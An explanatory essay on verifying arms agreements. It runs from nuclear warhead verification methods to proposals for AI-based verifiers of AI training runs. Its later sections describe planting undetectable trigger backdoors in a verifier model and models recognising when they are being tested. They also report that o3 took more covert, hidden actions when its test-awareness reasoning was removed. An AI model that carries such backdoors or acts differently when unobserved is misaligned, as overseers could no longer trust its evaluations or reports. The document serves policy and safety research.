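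The tests also involved no plutonium and no adversary. The device uses only twelve numbers, so a mock-up that emitted gamma rays in the same proportions would pass. The spectrum from IBX II was essentially identical to one from a modern instrument with the same kind of crystal, so the old hardware was not the obstacle. A more discriminating test would need more data and more computation, and Glaser and Kutt (2018), in *Vintage Verification*, accept that using old parts limits performance.

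### How far to trust an old chip

Kütt and Glaser give two reasons for trusting a machine built from old chips. One is that old chips are thousands or millions of times less capable than modern ones, so the machine is too weak to hide much. The other is that nobody making chips forty years ago could have planned to defeat an information barrier that had not yet been designed.

I find the first reason weaker than it looks.

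A hidden switch can be just a few instructions that compare one channel with a secret value and then jump to "pass", which would fit easily on any processor, including a 6502. The protection comes from the program's length of about 4,000 bytes, which is short enough for each side's experts to read every instruction and ask what it is for.

The second reason applies only to parts that are actually old. The 6502 is still in production, and its current maker estimates that total production may have reached ten billion. Labels and date stamps are easy to copy, and a modern chip inside an old-looking package would have room for hidden circuits. Kütt and Glaser planned to look for such substitutions by comparing high-resolution X-ray images with the known design, or by confirming the age and origin of each part.

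An image of the chip would expose a different circuit, but it could miss a change to the trace impurities in the silicon. A transistor's behaviour depends on these impurities, and a manufacturer can alter them without changing the shape of any wire, so the chip would look the same in an ordinary picture of its layout. Such a change is unlikely in a genuine chip from 1982, which is why the origin of the parts matters so much.

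The expansion cards are a more practical weakness, because the argument from age does not cover them. Both cards, which Kütt and Glaser designed themselves, include commercial components: a high-voltage module and a converter chip. A rigged converter could supply false numbers whenever it received a particular signal, and the 6502 would process them correctly and show a green light. Kütt and Glaser say ordinary discrete parts could replace the high-voltage module. They were also exploring punched cards in place of memory chips, so that people could see the program and the template.

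Testing the whole machine is another defence. In *Differential Fuzz Testing to Detect Tampering in Sensor Systems*, Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2025) propose challenging a measurement system with varied inputs and treating an unexpected response as a sign of tampering. This checks hardware and software together without taking the device apart, but it can miss a switch triggered only by an input outside the test.

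### Comparing warheads without recording them

An information barrier records secret information and then hides it. In 2012, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed equipment that never records it. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else.

In one illustration, Alice has two bags of marbles and wants to show Bob that they hold the same number without revealing that number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and pours the same random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles in them. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts those. If the totals match, the bags held equal numbers, but Bob cannot work out how many because he doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets. If Alice rigs one pair to hide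 a difference, there is a one in ten chance that Bob leaves that pair unchecked.

In the warhead version, the neutron counts from a reference warhead and an inspected one take the place of the bags. A beam of neutrons passes through each warhead onto an array of detectors. Before the measurement, the host loads a pair of arrays with identical random numbers, as Alice loads the buckets.

Each detector also discards most of its count. Suppose 137,531 neutrons arrive. Random variation is about the square root of this, or 371, so smaller differences are not meaningful, while the large digits might reveal the design. The proposed detector counts in blocks of 512, which gives 268 complete blocks, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 8, which is 4. If the host had preloaded a 5, the detector adds 4 to get 9, divides by 8 again, and shows the remainder, 1. An inspector who sees the 1 learns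 nothing, because every preloaded number from 0 to 7 was equally likely. If the matching detector behind the other warhead also shows 1, the two objects agree at that point.

In computer simulations, subtracting one array from the other detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium and the replacement of the metal by lead or plutonium dioxide. The detectors were hypothetical, however, and an electronic detector that discards part of its count would itself need authentication.

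The Princeton group later reported its first experiment in *Experimental Demonstration of a Physical Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Goldston and colleagues, 2015) and a further test in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). According to Popular Science's *How To Detect Nuclear Warheads Without Revealing Their Secrets*, the later test used bubbles to detect the neutrons. It distinguished one "true" arrangement of aluminium and steel cubes from several false ones without revealing any of the arrangements.

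In this version, the host preloads the complement of the expected image. If one detector should receive 300 neutrons through a thick part of the warhead and its neighbour 600 through a thin part, the host might preload them with 700 and 400. A genuine warhead then brings both counts to 1,000, so the inspector sees a uniform image apart from random noise.

### Hiding the answer in a metal foil

*Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016) describes another approach, which passes X-rays through the warhead. The nuclei of each isotope absorb X-rays at a few exact energies, so the more of an isotope the warhead contains, the fewer X-rays are left in the beam at those energies. The beam then strikes a foil containing the same isotopes, in amounts that only the host knows. Nuclei in the foil absorb some of the remaining X-rays at those energies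 and emit new ones, which a detector counts.

The count therefore depends on both the warhead and the foil. In a simplified example, a count of 1,200 could come from a warhead that lets through 30 percent of the relevant X-rays and a foil that would give 4,000 counts from the full beam. It could also come from a warhead that lets through 60 percent and a foil that would give 2,000. An inspector who doesn't know the foil's full-beam count cannot tell these cases apart. If the same foil gives the same count for the reference warhead and the inspected one, both warheads let through the same share of these X-rays.

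Because the detector has a single pixel, it gives no picture. Two differently shaped objects could produce the same count from one direction, so the inspectors repeat the comparison with the objects turned to several random angles. MIT News reports that the group tested the method on a simulated Soviet warhead, based on measurements American scientists made on a real one in 1989. In the simulations, a pair of 21-second measurements could detect standard hoaxes. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes a laboratory test of the method.

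Measuring a warhead from too many angles could reveal its shape. Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026), in *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, simulated 1,030 single-pixel measurements of simple round objects, added 1 percent noise, and reconstructed the objects' internal shells. They assumed that the object was perfectly round and that its centre was known, and they left the foil out of the calculation. Their result suggests that a treaty should limit the number of measurements, though it doesn't show that an inspector could do this to a real warhead. The inspecting party would want more measurements, since each new angle makes it harder for a fake of the wrong shape to pass.

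### A barrier made of 500 ordinary parts

The foil protects the secret without electronics, but earlier versions of the method still used digital equipment to record the data. Kowitt and colleagues removed the digital equipment from a version that uses neutrons. Their information barrier has no software and about 500 parts, such as resistors and capacitors, each around a centimetre in size. An inspector could X-ray any part, test it on a bench or cut it open.

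The device distinguishes neutrons of different energies by when they arrive, since faster neutrons arrive sooner. Uranium-235, the isotope that matters for weapons, strongly absorbs neutrons of one particular energy, which reach the detector about 56 microseconds after each pulse of the source. For its first count, the circuit includes only neutrons that arrive between 54 and 58 microseconds after the pulse. For comparison, it also counts those that arrive between 95 and 105 microseconds, where uranium has no such absorption. Dividing the first count by the second shows how much uranium-235 is in the way and prevents a host from imitating it with a material that absorbs neutrons of every energy.

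The ratio was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium, the stand-in for a genuine warhead component, and 0.482 for a depleted uranium hoax, a difference of six standard deviations. Only 15 of the 500 parts carry the raw signal, so the host can focus its search for leaks on those.

Kowitt and colleagues note that someone could still substitute a doctored part during manufacture or shipping, and that the design does not yet include a way to authenticate the detector, its power supply, the cables or the neutron source. They have not tested the device on plutonium or on fakes with the wrong shape. The circuit must also be physically adjusted to measure a different time window, whereas the vintage computer can be reprogrammed.

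They also suggest a form of random selection in which the inspecting party supplies *n* copies and the host takes apart all but two. They put the chance of undetected substitution at 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)], or about 2 percent for ten copies, which is the chance that two doctored copies both survive. If a single doctored copy were enough to leak the secret, the chance would be 2/*n*, or 20 percent for ten copies.

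### A mask that cancels identical objects

The Princeton and MIT methods both rely on a component whose details are hidden from the inspecting party. In the *COGNIZANT Final Summary Report*, Marleau (2025) argues that these components, the preloaded detectors and the secret foils, are themselves physical information barriers, which make authentication harder. His group at Sandia uses a method that needs no secret component.

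A single detector sits inside a rotating mask, with one object on each side. Wherever the mask is open towards one object, the opposite part of the mask is closed towards the other. If the upper half of each object emits 600 neutrons towards the detector and the lower half emits 400, the detector counts 1,000 when the mask exposes the top of the first object and the bottom of the second, and 1,000 again when it turns to expose the other halves. If the second object instead emits 500 from each half, the counts are 1,100 and then 900, and this variation shows that the objects differ.

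Marleau, Krentz-Wee and Schuster (2018), in *Proof of concept demonstration of CONFIDANTE*, tested an early version of the device on shells of plutonium dioxide. A matched pair produced only noise over 25 hours. When they rotated one of the shells, the device detected the mismatch, and the data were good enough to reconstruct an image of the difference. An honest host whose warheads differed slightly could therefore reveal part of the design.

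The inspectors see less in *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (Sweany, Marleau and colleagues, 2025). According to Marleau's account, they may open and examine the equipment, and they test it with a trusted neutron source. The host then positions the two objects and the mask. The inspectors set an upper and a lower limit on a simple counter, start it, and check afterwards whether either alarm has gone off, but they never see the count. The host moves the mask and they repeat the test for an agreed number of positions.

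In the laboratory, the group moved sources along ring-shaped paths and tested both matching pairs of rings and pairs whose radii differed by 2 centimetres. Over twenty trials, the alarm rate for mismatched pairs agreed with the model's predictions within the uncertainties. In August 2025 the group took two prototypes to the Pantex plant in Texas and measured two assemblies that resemble nuclear weapons but contain no high explosive. Marleau reports that the data showed both a match and a mismatch. If no identical pair was available, the plan allowed the team to use two measurements of the same object as the matching case, which is an easier test than comparing two separately made warheads.

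This equipment is simple enough for both sides to examine, though an earlier description assumes that the host controls the motor that turns the mask. Inspectors can check by eye that the mask has moved.

### What a match can establish

Each of these comparisons shows only that two objects are alike in the properties the beam or detector can measure. If the reference is a fake, every copy of the fake will pass. Marleau notes that the parties could compare warheads in pairs now and add a trusted one later, since a genuine warhead that matches any of them would authenticate the rest. A match also does not show whether the host has more warheads elsewhere, or what happens to this one after the inspectors leave. Kowitt and colleagues observe that no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an agreement with another state.

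These devices can be simple because they only check whether a physical object matches a reference. Two warheads of the same type should produce similar results when probed with neutrons. AI training runs have no such reference, because two lawful runs may not resemble each other and a forbidden run can look much like a permitted one. Even in warhead research, some scientists are moving towards more complex verifiers. A group at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, for example, has combined a zero-knowledge protocol with deep learning.

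## The argument that capable verifiers cannot be trusted

Engineers working on nuclear treaties have spent decades trying to make verifiers simpler, while proposals for AI agreements call for verifiers that can read code and judge what it is for. An argument with four premises suggests that these two aims conflict:

1. Both parties to a treaty must trust the same verifier.
2. A party can trust a verifier only by inspecting its insides.
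3. Only simple verifiers can be inspected in this way.
4. The treaty questions that matter most need verifiers that are not simple.

If all four premises are true, no verifier is both useful and trusted. Premises 1 to 3 imply that a verifier acceptable to both sides must be simple, and premise 4 implies that a simple verifier can't answer the important questions.

The argument works only if "simple" means the same thing in premises 3 and 4. In premise 3, a system is simple if a party's experts can go through every part and explain what it is for. A task could be far beyond a radiation counter and still within reach of a 20,000-line program, which a team could read in 100 days at 200 lines a day. So a defender of premise 4 has to show that the task is too hard for any system that experts could read, not just too hard for a counter.

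### What would make each premise false

Both parties need to trust the same verifier because the evidence contains the host's secrets. When evidence contains no secrets, the inspecting party can analyse it at home with any equipment it likes, and the host has no reason to care whether that equipment is trustworthy. American and Soviet satellite monitoring worked this way. With secret evidence, the host must trust the machine before letting it read the evidence, and the inspecting party must trust it before accepting its findings. Premise 1 would be false if each side could use its own verifier on the secret evidence and they could still agree on an answer.

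Premise 2 rests on the fear that a rival who helps to build a verification tool could insert a "verification backdoor" and use it to feign compliance. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) describe this risk in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They expect backdoors to be much harder to hide in some tools than in others, and they suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws. The premise would be false if a party could get enough assurance without looking inside the verifier, for example from its record on test cases or from an independent check of each answer. Governments already trust human inspectors without being able to examine their brains, though each government mostly trusts its own inspectors.

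Premise 3 is a claim about current techniques, so research could overturn it. It would be false if someone could determine from a large network's weights everything relevant that the network does, or prove that the network meets the treaty's requirements. Bucknall and colleagues described methods for proving properties of machine-learning systems as "severely underdeveloped" and inadequate for language models.

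Negotiators could make premise 4 false by replacing hard questions with easier ones, as they have done before. New START, the US-Russian treaty whose term ended in February 2026, counted every heavy bomber as carrying one warhead, however many it actually carried. To apply that rule, each side needed to know only how many bombers the other had. In the Federation of American Scientists report *Inspections without Inspectors*, Morić and Korda (2025) suggest similar rules for missiles.

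An AI agreement could use the same approach. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* considers a deal in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set amount of computation. Officials could check the amount using data-centre logs or signed records from the chips, without determining what the training was for. Such rules are easy to verify because they ignore part of what the parties care about. A bomber with a dozen missiles counted the same as one with none, and a dangerous training run just under the limit would be allowed.

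### Questions that fixed measurements cannot answer

The best evidence for premise 4 comes from questions about what a computation is for. American inspectors could distinguish two Soviet missiles by measuring neutrons and relying on an agreed reading. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) points out that a military AI model's weights and code give no comparable external sign of whether it will escalate a conflict or obey a launch order that its makers told it to refuse.

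The same is true of the work inside a data centre. Suppose one company trains a model to find security flaws so it can repair them, and another trains a model to find them so it can break into foreign networks. The two jobs might use the same chips for the same number of hours and draw the same power. An inspector would have to look for the difference in the training data, tests and project documents, and might still find the evidence ambiguous.

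Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, explain why existing cryptography is little help. Cryptography lets several parties compute an answer from private data without showing the data to one another, but someone first has to write the question as a circuit, a fixed sequence of arithmetic or logical steps. Circuits suit comparisons, thresholds and exact matches. Duddu and He argue that other questions can't be reduced to a circuit, such as whether the symptoms described in a medical note are consistent with stable angina.

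A neural network that takes an input of fixed length is itself a circuit, though it may have billions of steps. Nobody knows how to write a small circuit for the question. Duddu and He report that cryptographers can already run language models on encrypted data, but that each token (a word or part of a word) takes hundreds of seconds. At 200 seconds per token, a 500-token answer would take about 28 hours.

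Satellite monitoring also benefits from complex software. Morić and Korda propose an agreement that would replace on-site inspections, which Russia opposes, with satellite observation and measures to make weapons easier to see. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud. An algorithm would find, classify and count bombers in the radar images, then direct a sharper optical camera to read codes painted on the aircraft. Morić and Korda illustrate the method with 2020 radar images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base.

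Radar can also reveal that something has moved between two satellite passes. The satellite records the strength of each echo and its phase, the point in the wave's cycle at which the echo arrives. With a 3-centimetre wave, ground that rises 1 millimetre towards the satellite shortens the round trip by 2 millimetres, which shifts the phase by a fifteenth of a cycle. Undisturbed ground gives matching phases on both passes. A truck that crosses it changes the phases, even if its tracks are invisible in a photograph. Morić and Korda suggest using this to watch warhead storage sites. The host could cover the roads with compacted sand, which shows disturbance clearly, or lay metal chains across them that a truck would move but the wind would not. Software would alert analysts to unusual activity.

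One alert proves little, so analysts have to combine many weak signals. Suppose they think there is a 1 percent chance that weapons left a site in a given week, and they find a clue that is three times as likely if weapons left as if they did not. The chance rises to about 3 percent. Five independent clues of that strength would raise it from 1 percent to 71 percent.

A pocket calculator can do that sum. It is harder to extract the clues from the images and work out which of them are independent. A snowplough might disturb the sand, shift the chains and leave tracks at the gate, and then the three clues together would be little stronger evidence than one. A network trained on years of images might learn such patterns, whereas programmers writing a readable program would have to anticipate them.

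This is good evidence that capable software is useful, but it gives the four-premise argument less support than it seems to. Each government can run its own software on its own satellite images, so premise 1 does not apply. Human analysts can also do much of the work. According to *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda 2026), open-source researchers discovered 320 new missile silos in China in 2021. And some questions cannot be answered from satellite images alone, whatever the software. Morić and Korda accept that satellites could count the warhead-carrying vehicles on an exposed missile but could not tell nuclear ones from decoys.

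All four premises seem plausible together when the verifier must interpret secret evidence, such as the code in a rival's data centre. In these cases, the verifier's capability also threatens the host. War on the Rocks notes that better AI analysis improves detection but also helps the inspecting party infer things it was never meant to learn. A verifier that understands training code well enough to judge its purpose can also describe the trade secrets it contains.

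### A capable model as a trusted third party

Two people who want to compare secrets could give them to an honest friend, who would announce only the result. Cryptographers have developed complex methods for when no such friend exists. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage et al., 2025) proposes using an AI model in place of the friend.

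In their simplest example, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer. They agree on a model, a prompt that asks which of two numbers is bigger, the form of the inputs, and two permitted outputs, "first" and "second". The model runs in a closed environment and forgets the numbers afterwards. Cryptography can already solve this problem, but the same arrangement would work for questions that nobody can write as a small circuit.

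Another of their examples closely resembles treaty verification. A regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data safely, and the company wants to protect its business secrets. The two agree on a model and a prompt, and the model reads the company's code and database. It can answer only YES or NO, and both sides get a notification if it finds a violation. If the regulator were an inspecting party and the company a host, this would be the AI information barrier that Scher and Thiergart suggested.

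Shumailov and colleagues set three conditions. The model must keep no memory of what it reads. The system must restrict where information can go, and the participants must be able to verify those restrictions and the model's identity. The model must also be trustworthy and good enough at the task. They wrote that all three conditions were only partially achievable.

To show what full compliance might look like, Shumailov and colleagues imagine a chip with a publicly available model built into it. The participants would X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints, put it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and cut the power to clear its memory. These precautions would largely satisfy the host, but they would reassure the inspecting party less, because a chip containing a model with a backdoor would match that model's blueprints perfectly. Shumailov and colleagues assume that someone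 has already vetted the model and found it free of known vulnerabilities and backdoors. Premises 2 and 3 together imply that rival governments could not do such vetting, so the proposal does not answer the argument.

Shumailov and colleagues say that, with present hardware, participants can fully confirm what is running only if the model and the surrounding software are open. But publishing the model lets anyone search for inputs that fool it. A host could rewrite the records of a forbidden training run thousands of times, test each version on its own copy of the model, and submit one that gets the answer "consistent". It could do this even if the model had no backdoor. A host that knows a plutonium detector's threshold can also exploit that knowledge, but it still has to put enough plutonium in the box.

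The group also ran a small test of capability. They gave the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash a thousand random networks of points, each point in one of three colours, and asked whether each colouring was correct, meaning that no linked points shared a colour. The model recognised only 14 percent of the correct colourings. Of the colourings it labelled correct, 83 percent were in fact correct, and its overall accuracy was 35 percent. If these figures all describe the same trials, about 73 percent of the colourings were correct, so a program that labelled every colouring correct would have been right twice as often as the model. Current models are far stronger, so the result is weak evidence of what a verifier could do now. Shumailov and colleagues also noticed that the model was better at writing a program to check the colouring than at checking it directly, and the parties could read such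 a program.

Duddu and He describe their system as the first to put the idea into practice. They run language models inside a trusted execution environment, an area of a chip that other software on the machine cannot read. When a participant asks what is running there, the chip computes a hash of the code, adds a random number the participant has just chosen, and signs both with a secret key. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer.

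Every participant has to trust the company that made the chip, and Duddu and He give Intel and Nvidia as examples. In a US-China agreement, Chinese officials would have to trust an American company's signature. The design also does not protect against side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from a chip's timing or power use. Even with a genuine chip, the signature proves only that the approved model is running, which is the comparison Brotz considered easy.

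They also found that protecting the hardware was not enough, because the models could reveal sensitive inputs in their answers. They retrained the model to resist this and added a monitor that rewrites suspicious outputs. Both sides would have to trust these additions as well. A verifier limited to two possible answers would leak much less and might not need them.

### A neural network in place of the template warhead

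Researchers have also proposed a learned verifier for nuclear warheads, where a simple measurement is at least possible. In *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*, Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) at the China Institute of Atomic Energy want to do without a template warhead, partly because a template can verify only warheads of the same design. They also object that information barriers are so complex that each side has to trust the other not to have hidden a backdoor.

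In their scheme, a source beside the warhead emits low-energy neutrons that split uranium-235 but very little uranium-238. The splitting nuclei release faster neutrons, which pass through a polythene wall and reach an array of bubble detectors. The detectors do not respond to low-energy neutrons, so the source does not interfere with the measurement.

The wall that protects the design is 10 centimetres thick and has 400 holes in a 20 by 20 grid. The host fills 60 percent of the holes with polythene rods, in a random arrangement that it keeps secret. The rods deflect the neutrons, so the pattern on the detectors no longer shows the warhead's round shape. Because the host always fills the same share of the holes, the wall weakens the signal by about the same amount each time, so the counts still indicate how much uranium-235 is present. A host that left out some rods could make a depleted warhead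 look brighter, so inspectors would need to confirm how many rods it had used without seeing where they were.

There are about 10^115 ways to fill 240 of the 400 holes, and each produces a somewhat different pattern of counts, so nobody could list every pattern that a genuine warhead might cause. Lyu and colleagues instead simulate a sample of cases and train a network to generalise from them. The simulation follows individual neutrons through a model of the experiment and uses random numbers to decide each collision. The network receives the detector counts and learns to output 1 for a genuine warhead and 0 for a fake.

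The published example of a genuine warhead has a 12-kilogram uranium core that is 96.3 percent uranium-235, or about 11.6 kilograms of that isotope. In one of the illustrated fakes, the enrichment falls to 49 percent, which leaves about 5.9 kilograms of uranium-235. In another, 4 kilograms of the uranium are missing, which leaves about 7.7 kilograms of uranium-235. The published results do not include a case in which the host removes only a few hundred grams.

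Under the proposed procedure, the host declares its nuclear material, and the two parties jointly run the simulations, train the network and seal the software. The inspecting party then picks numbered sets of rods and detectors at random, the host builds the wall, and the inspectors turn on the source and feed the counts into the network.

The network's added capability would let inspectors work without a reference warhead and, in principle, check any design covered by the training. For this reason, Lyu and colleagues added other warhead designs to the validation samples. They also added loose pieces of uranium with the same mass and enrichment as a warhead's core, and they wanted the network to accept these as genuine. They reasoned that a network that accepts loose pieces cannot be relying on the warhead's design. But such a network is in effect an attribute test for mass and enrichment,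 so a host could present loose uranium and keep the warhead.

All of this took place in simulation. Lyu and colleagues do not report the error rate, the number of training samples, or the number of layers or weights. The input size is also unclear, since they describe an array of 256 detectors in one place and 1,024 in another. The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector*, a South China Morning Post article, mentions millions of simulated components and "extremely high accuracy", but neither claim appears in the paper.

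The paper's figure of 1 in 65,536 is the chance that a cheat passes all 16 rounds of an illustrative zero-knowledge proof, given a one in two chance of passing each round. It is not the network's error rate. A network's mistakes need not be independent from round to round. Each round measures the same object behind a different wall, so if the network misjudges a certain fake, that fake could pass round after round.

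Repetition may also weaken the secrecy, because averaging the counts from many random walls could cancel out the effect of the individual arrangements and reveal some of the warhead's shape. Lyu and colleagues show that single arrangements hide the shape, but do not examine what an inspector could learn from many.

The task may also not need a neural network. Lyu and colleagues say that the fakes produce visibly fewer neutrons. Adding up the detector counts and comparing the total with a threshold might catch both fakes, and the Apple IIe in Kütt and Glaser's device could do that. Lyu and colleagues do not report testing this method. A network would be more useful across different designs, because the layers around the core change how many neutrons escape, and one threshold might not suit them all. But the other designs are secret, so outsiders cannot judge how well the network handles them.

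Lyu and colleagues' network is harder to inspect than Kütt and Glaser's device. An expert can read the device's rule, which compares twelve numbers with a template, and work out which objects will pass. Lyu and colleagues offer no way for a rival to inspect the network's weights, and rely instead on joint training and sealing. Sealing prevents anyone from changing the network later, but it also preserves anything hidden in it during training.

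Even a small network, with 1,024 inputs, a single layer of 100 units and one output, would have 102,601 learned numbers, and reading them all would not show which patterns of counts it accepts.

The secret wall would also give a dishonest host a convenient trigger. If the host slipped some mislabelled simulations into the training data, the network might learn to accept any object behind one particular arrangement of rods. The inspectors could test the sealed network on thousands of other arrangements without finding the problem, and the host could use the trigger arrangement whenever it had a fake to hide.

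## Testing a verifier on known cases without looking inside

Black-box validation judges a verifier only by its answers on test cases. People already trust many things on their record alone. A hospital hires a radiologist because she has read thousands of scans correctly, and most owners of a kitchen scale have never taken it apart, but they can put a known weight on it. These examples count against Premise 2, which holds that a party can trust a verifier only by inspecting its insides.

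AI systems are in some ways better suited than people to testing on known cases. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on auditing AI, says that an auditor can easily question an AI system repeatedly, and that the method works whatever the system's internal design. A human expert would get tired and remember earlier questions. The paper also says that the results faithfully reflect how the system would behave in practice, but later evidence makes this harder to accept.

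### How a joint trial would run

In the invented data-centre agreement, the verifier reads a record of computing work and labels it "consistent" or "investigate". To test it, the parties need records whose correct label they already know. Engineers from each side could write some of these, including records of lawful jobs and of forbidden jobs disguised as lawful ones.

Each side keeps its cases secret until the trial. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that developers who know the tests can adjust a system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Before the trial, each side publishes a commitment, a hash of every case together with its right answer, so that nobody can change which answer counts as right after seeing the verifier's output.

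The two sides will sometimes disagree about whether a job is forbidden. Dropping the disputed cases is easy, but the trial would then cover only clear ones, and the verifier's record would overstate how well it performs on the cases that cause diplomatic trouble.

The parties can pick the trial machines at random from a larger batch, as they would with warhead detectors, and compare hashes to confirm that the program they tested is the one in use. This comparison has to cover more than the model's weights. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that a system built around a model may behave quite differently from the model by itself, depending, for example, on whether it must ask for clarification or confirm a plan before acting. The parties would therefore need to fix the verifier's written instructions, any filters on its inputs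 and outputs, and the settings that control randomness in its answers. Changing any of these would require a new trial with new cases, since both sides would have seen the old ones.

### What 3,000 clean tests establish

If a verifier gives the wrong answer on a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that it gets all *n* independently drawn test cases right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For an error rate of 0.1 percent and 3,000 cases, this is 0.999^3,000, or about 5 percent. If the verifier makes no errors in 3,000 cases, the parties can say with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below about 0.1 percent. In general, *n* tests without an error give an upper bound of about 3/*n* at this confidence level. A single error among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16 percent.

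The parties have to measure missed violations and false alarms separately. Suppose one real record in 1,000 is forbidden and the trial uses the same mix. A useless verifier that always answered "consistent" would make about three mistakes in 3,000 cases, an error rate of about 0.1 percent. To put a 0.1 percent bound on each kind of mistake, the parties need 3,000 forbidden cases and 3,000 lawful ones. If an engineer takes a day to write a convincing forbidden record, writing 3,000 of them would take 12 engineers a working year.

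The engineers might save time by writing 30 records and making 100 variations of each. If the verifier tends to get all the variations of a record right or all of them wrong, the trial amounts to only 30 tests, and the upper bound on its error rate is about 10 percent.

The bound also applies only to cases like those in the trial. A host with its own copy of the verifier can search for forbidden records that pass, whereas the radiologist's patients do not choose their tumours to fool her. If the verifier wrongly passes one in every 1,000 disguised versions of a forbidden record, then by the same calculation as before, a host that makes 3,000 independent tries has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that passes. An error rate that would be excellent in a hospital may therefore be too high when the host can search this way.

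### A trigger that tests will not find

The host could do better still if someone on its side had tampered with the verifier's training to make it answer "consistent" whenever a record contains a particular 40-bit pattern. Forty bits is about twelve decimal digits, so the host could hide the pattern in the last three digits of four chip-hour figures.

The trigger could be any of 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, patterns. If each test record carries a random pattern, a million tests have about a one in a million chance of including the trigger. The inspecting party would need about 760 billion tests for an even chance of hitting it, which would take 24 years at 1,000 tests a second. Every test would have to use a forbidden record, because "consistent" is the right answer for a lawful record and would arouse no suspicion. Even after a hit, the inspectors would see one wrong answer among billions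 and might put it down to chance.

A million error-free tests would still give a correct upper bound of about three errors in a million. On random forbidden records, the rigged verifier might be wrong only once in a trillion. But the host would put the pattern in every forbidden record it submitted, and every one would pass.

The inspecting party could also plant a trigger in the verifier. If the verifier answered "investigate" whenever a record mentioned a certain unreleased chip, the false alarms would show the inspecting party where the host was using it. The host's tests would miss this unless one of its cases mentioned the chip.

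Better tests cannot always detect tampering. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient tester without the secret key can find even one input on which the altered classifier answers differently from the original.

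The parties could try to disable a trigger without finding it. Rounding every chip-hour figure to the nearest thousand would erase the twelve digits in the example. Goldwasser and colleagues find that a related defence, adding random noise to each input, works only if the defender knows roughly how large the trigger's changes can be. A trainer who knows what noise to expect can prepare a trigger that survives it. In a record full of code, the trigger could be the order of the functions or the choice of variable names, and the parties could not scramble everything without destroying the evidence.

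### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had deliberately programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run cleaner during it. Large AI models can also learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. An early sign came in 2024, when Claude 3 Opus wrote during a retrieval exercise that someone might have inserted an odd sentence to see if it was paying attention.

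In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests of AI systems from ordinary use. They collected 413 transcripts of AI systems taking tests and 333 from ordinary use, and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the exchange served a real need or was meant to assess the system. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "this is a test" rating than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers scored higher than that developer's older ones.

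The models may be partly detecting writing style, because every model that judged the transcripts found those by Claude models more like ordinary use. The questions also prompt the models to think about tests, so the scores do not show how often models think about tests without being asked.

More realistic tests are harder to recognise. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, built a detailed imitation of a coding assistant at work. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) report in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that when the imitation involved everyday tasks, the best model could tell it from a real session only 62 percent of the time, when guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The models could still tell the two apart when the task offered a chance to sabotage AI safety research. Across the research scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned unprompted that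 it might be in a test in 26.5 percent of cases, or 36.3 percent when it could reason in writing first. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7 percent and 17.1 percent respectively.

Souly and colleagues point out that a verifier's suspicion of being tested may do little harm if the task itself causes it. A verifier might suspect a test whenever it reads a forbidden record, because such records are rare. It would then also suspect a test when it met a genuine violation, so the trial would still be a fair guide to its behaviour. Clues that appear only in tests, such as invented company names or unusually tidy logs, are harmful. The parties could avoid many of these clues by using old records of real work as their lawful cases, but nobody has a stock of real forbidden records.

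#### Whether recognition changes behaviour

In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a study with OpenAI that tried to measure directly how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. The researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's model o3 and counted its covert actions, in which it hid what it was doing. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent when the researchers removed passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent.

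Other experiments have found smaller effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which similar edits had at most small effects on the answers of reasoning models with public weights. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test in its model Claude Opus 4.6, some misbehaviour, such as cooperating with harmful instructions, increased modestly, while other measures changed little. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's caution that suspecting a test may be part of how the model spots people trying to misuse it, in which case the suspicion would also protect real users.

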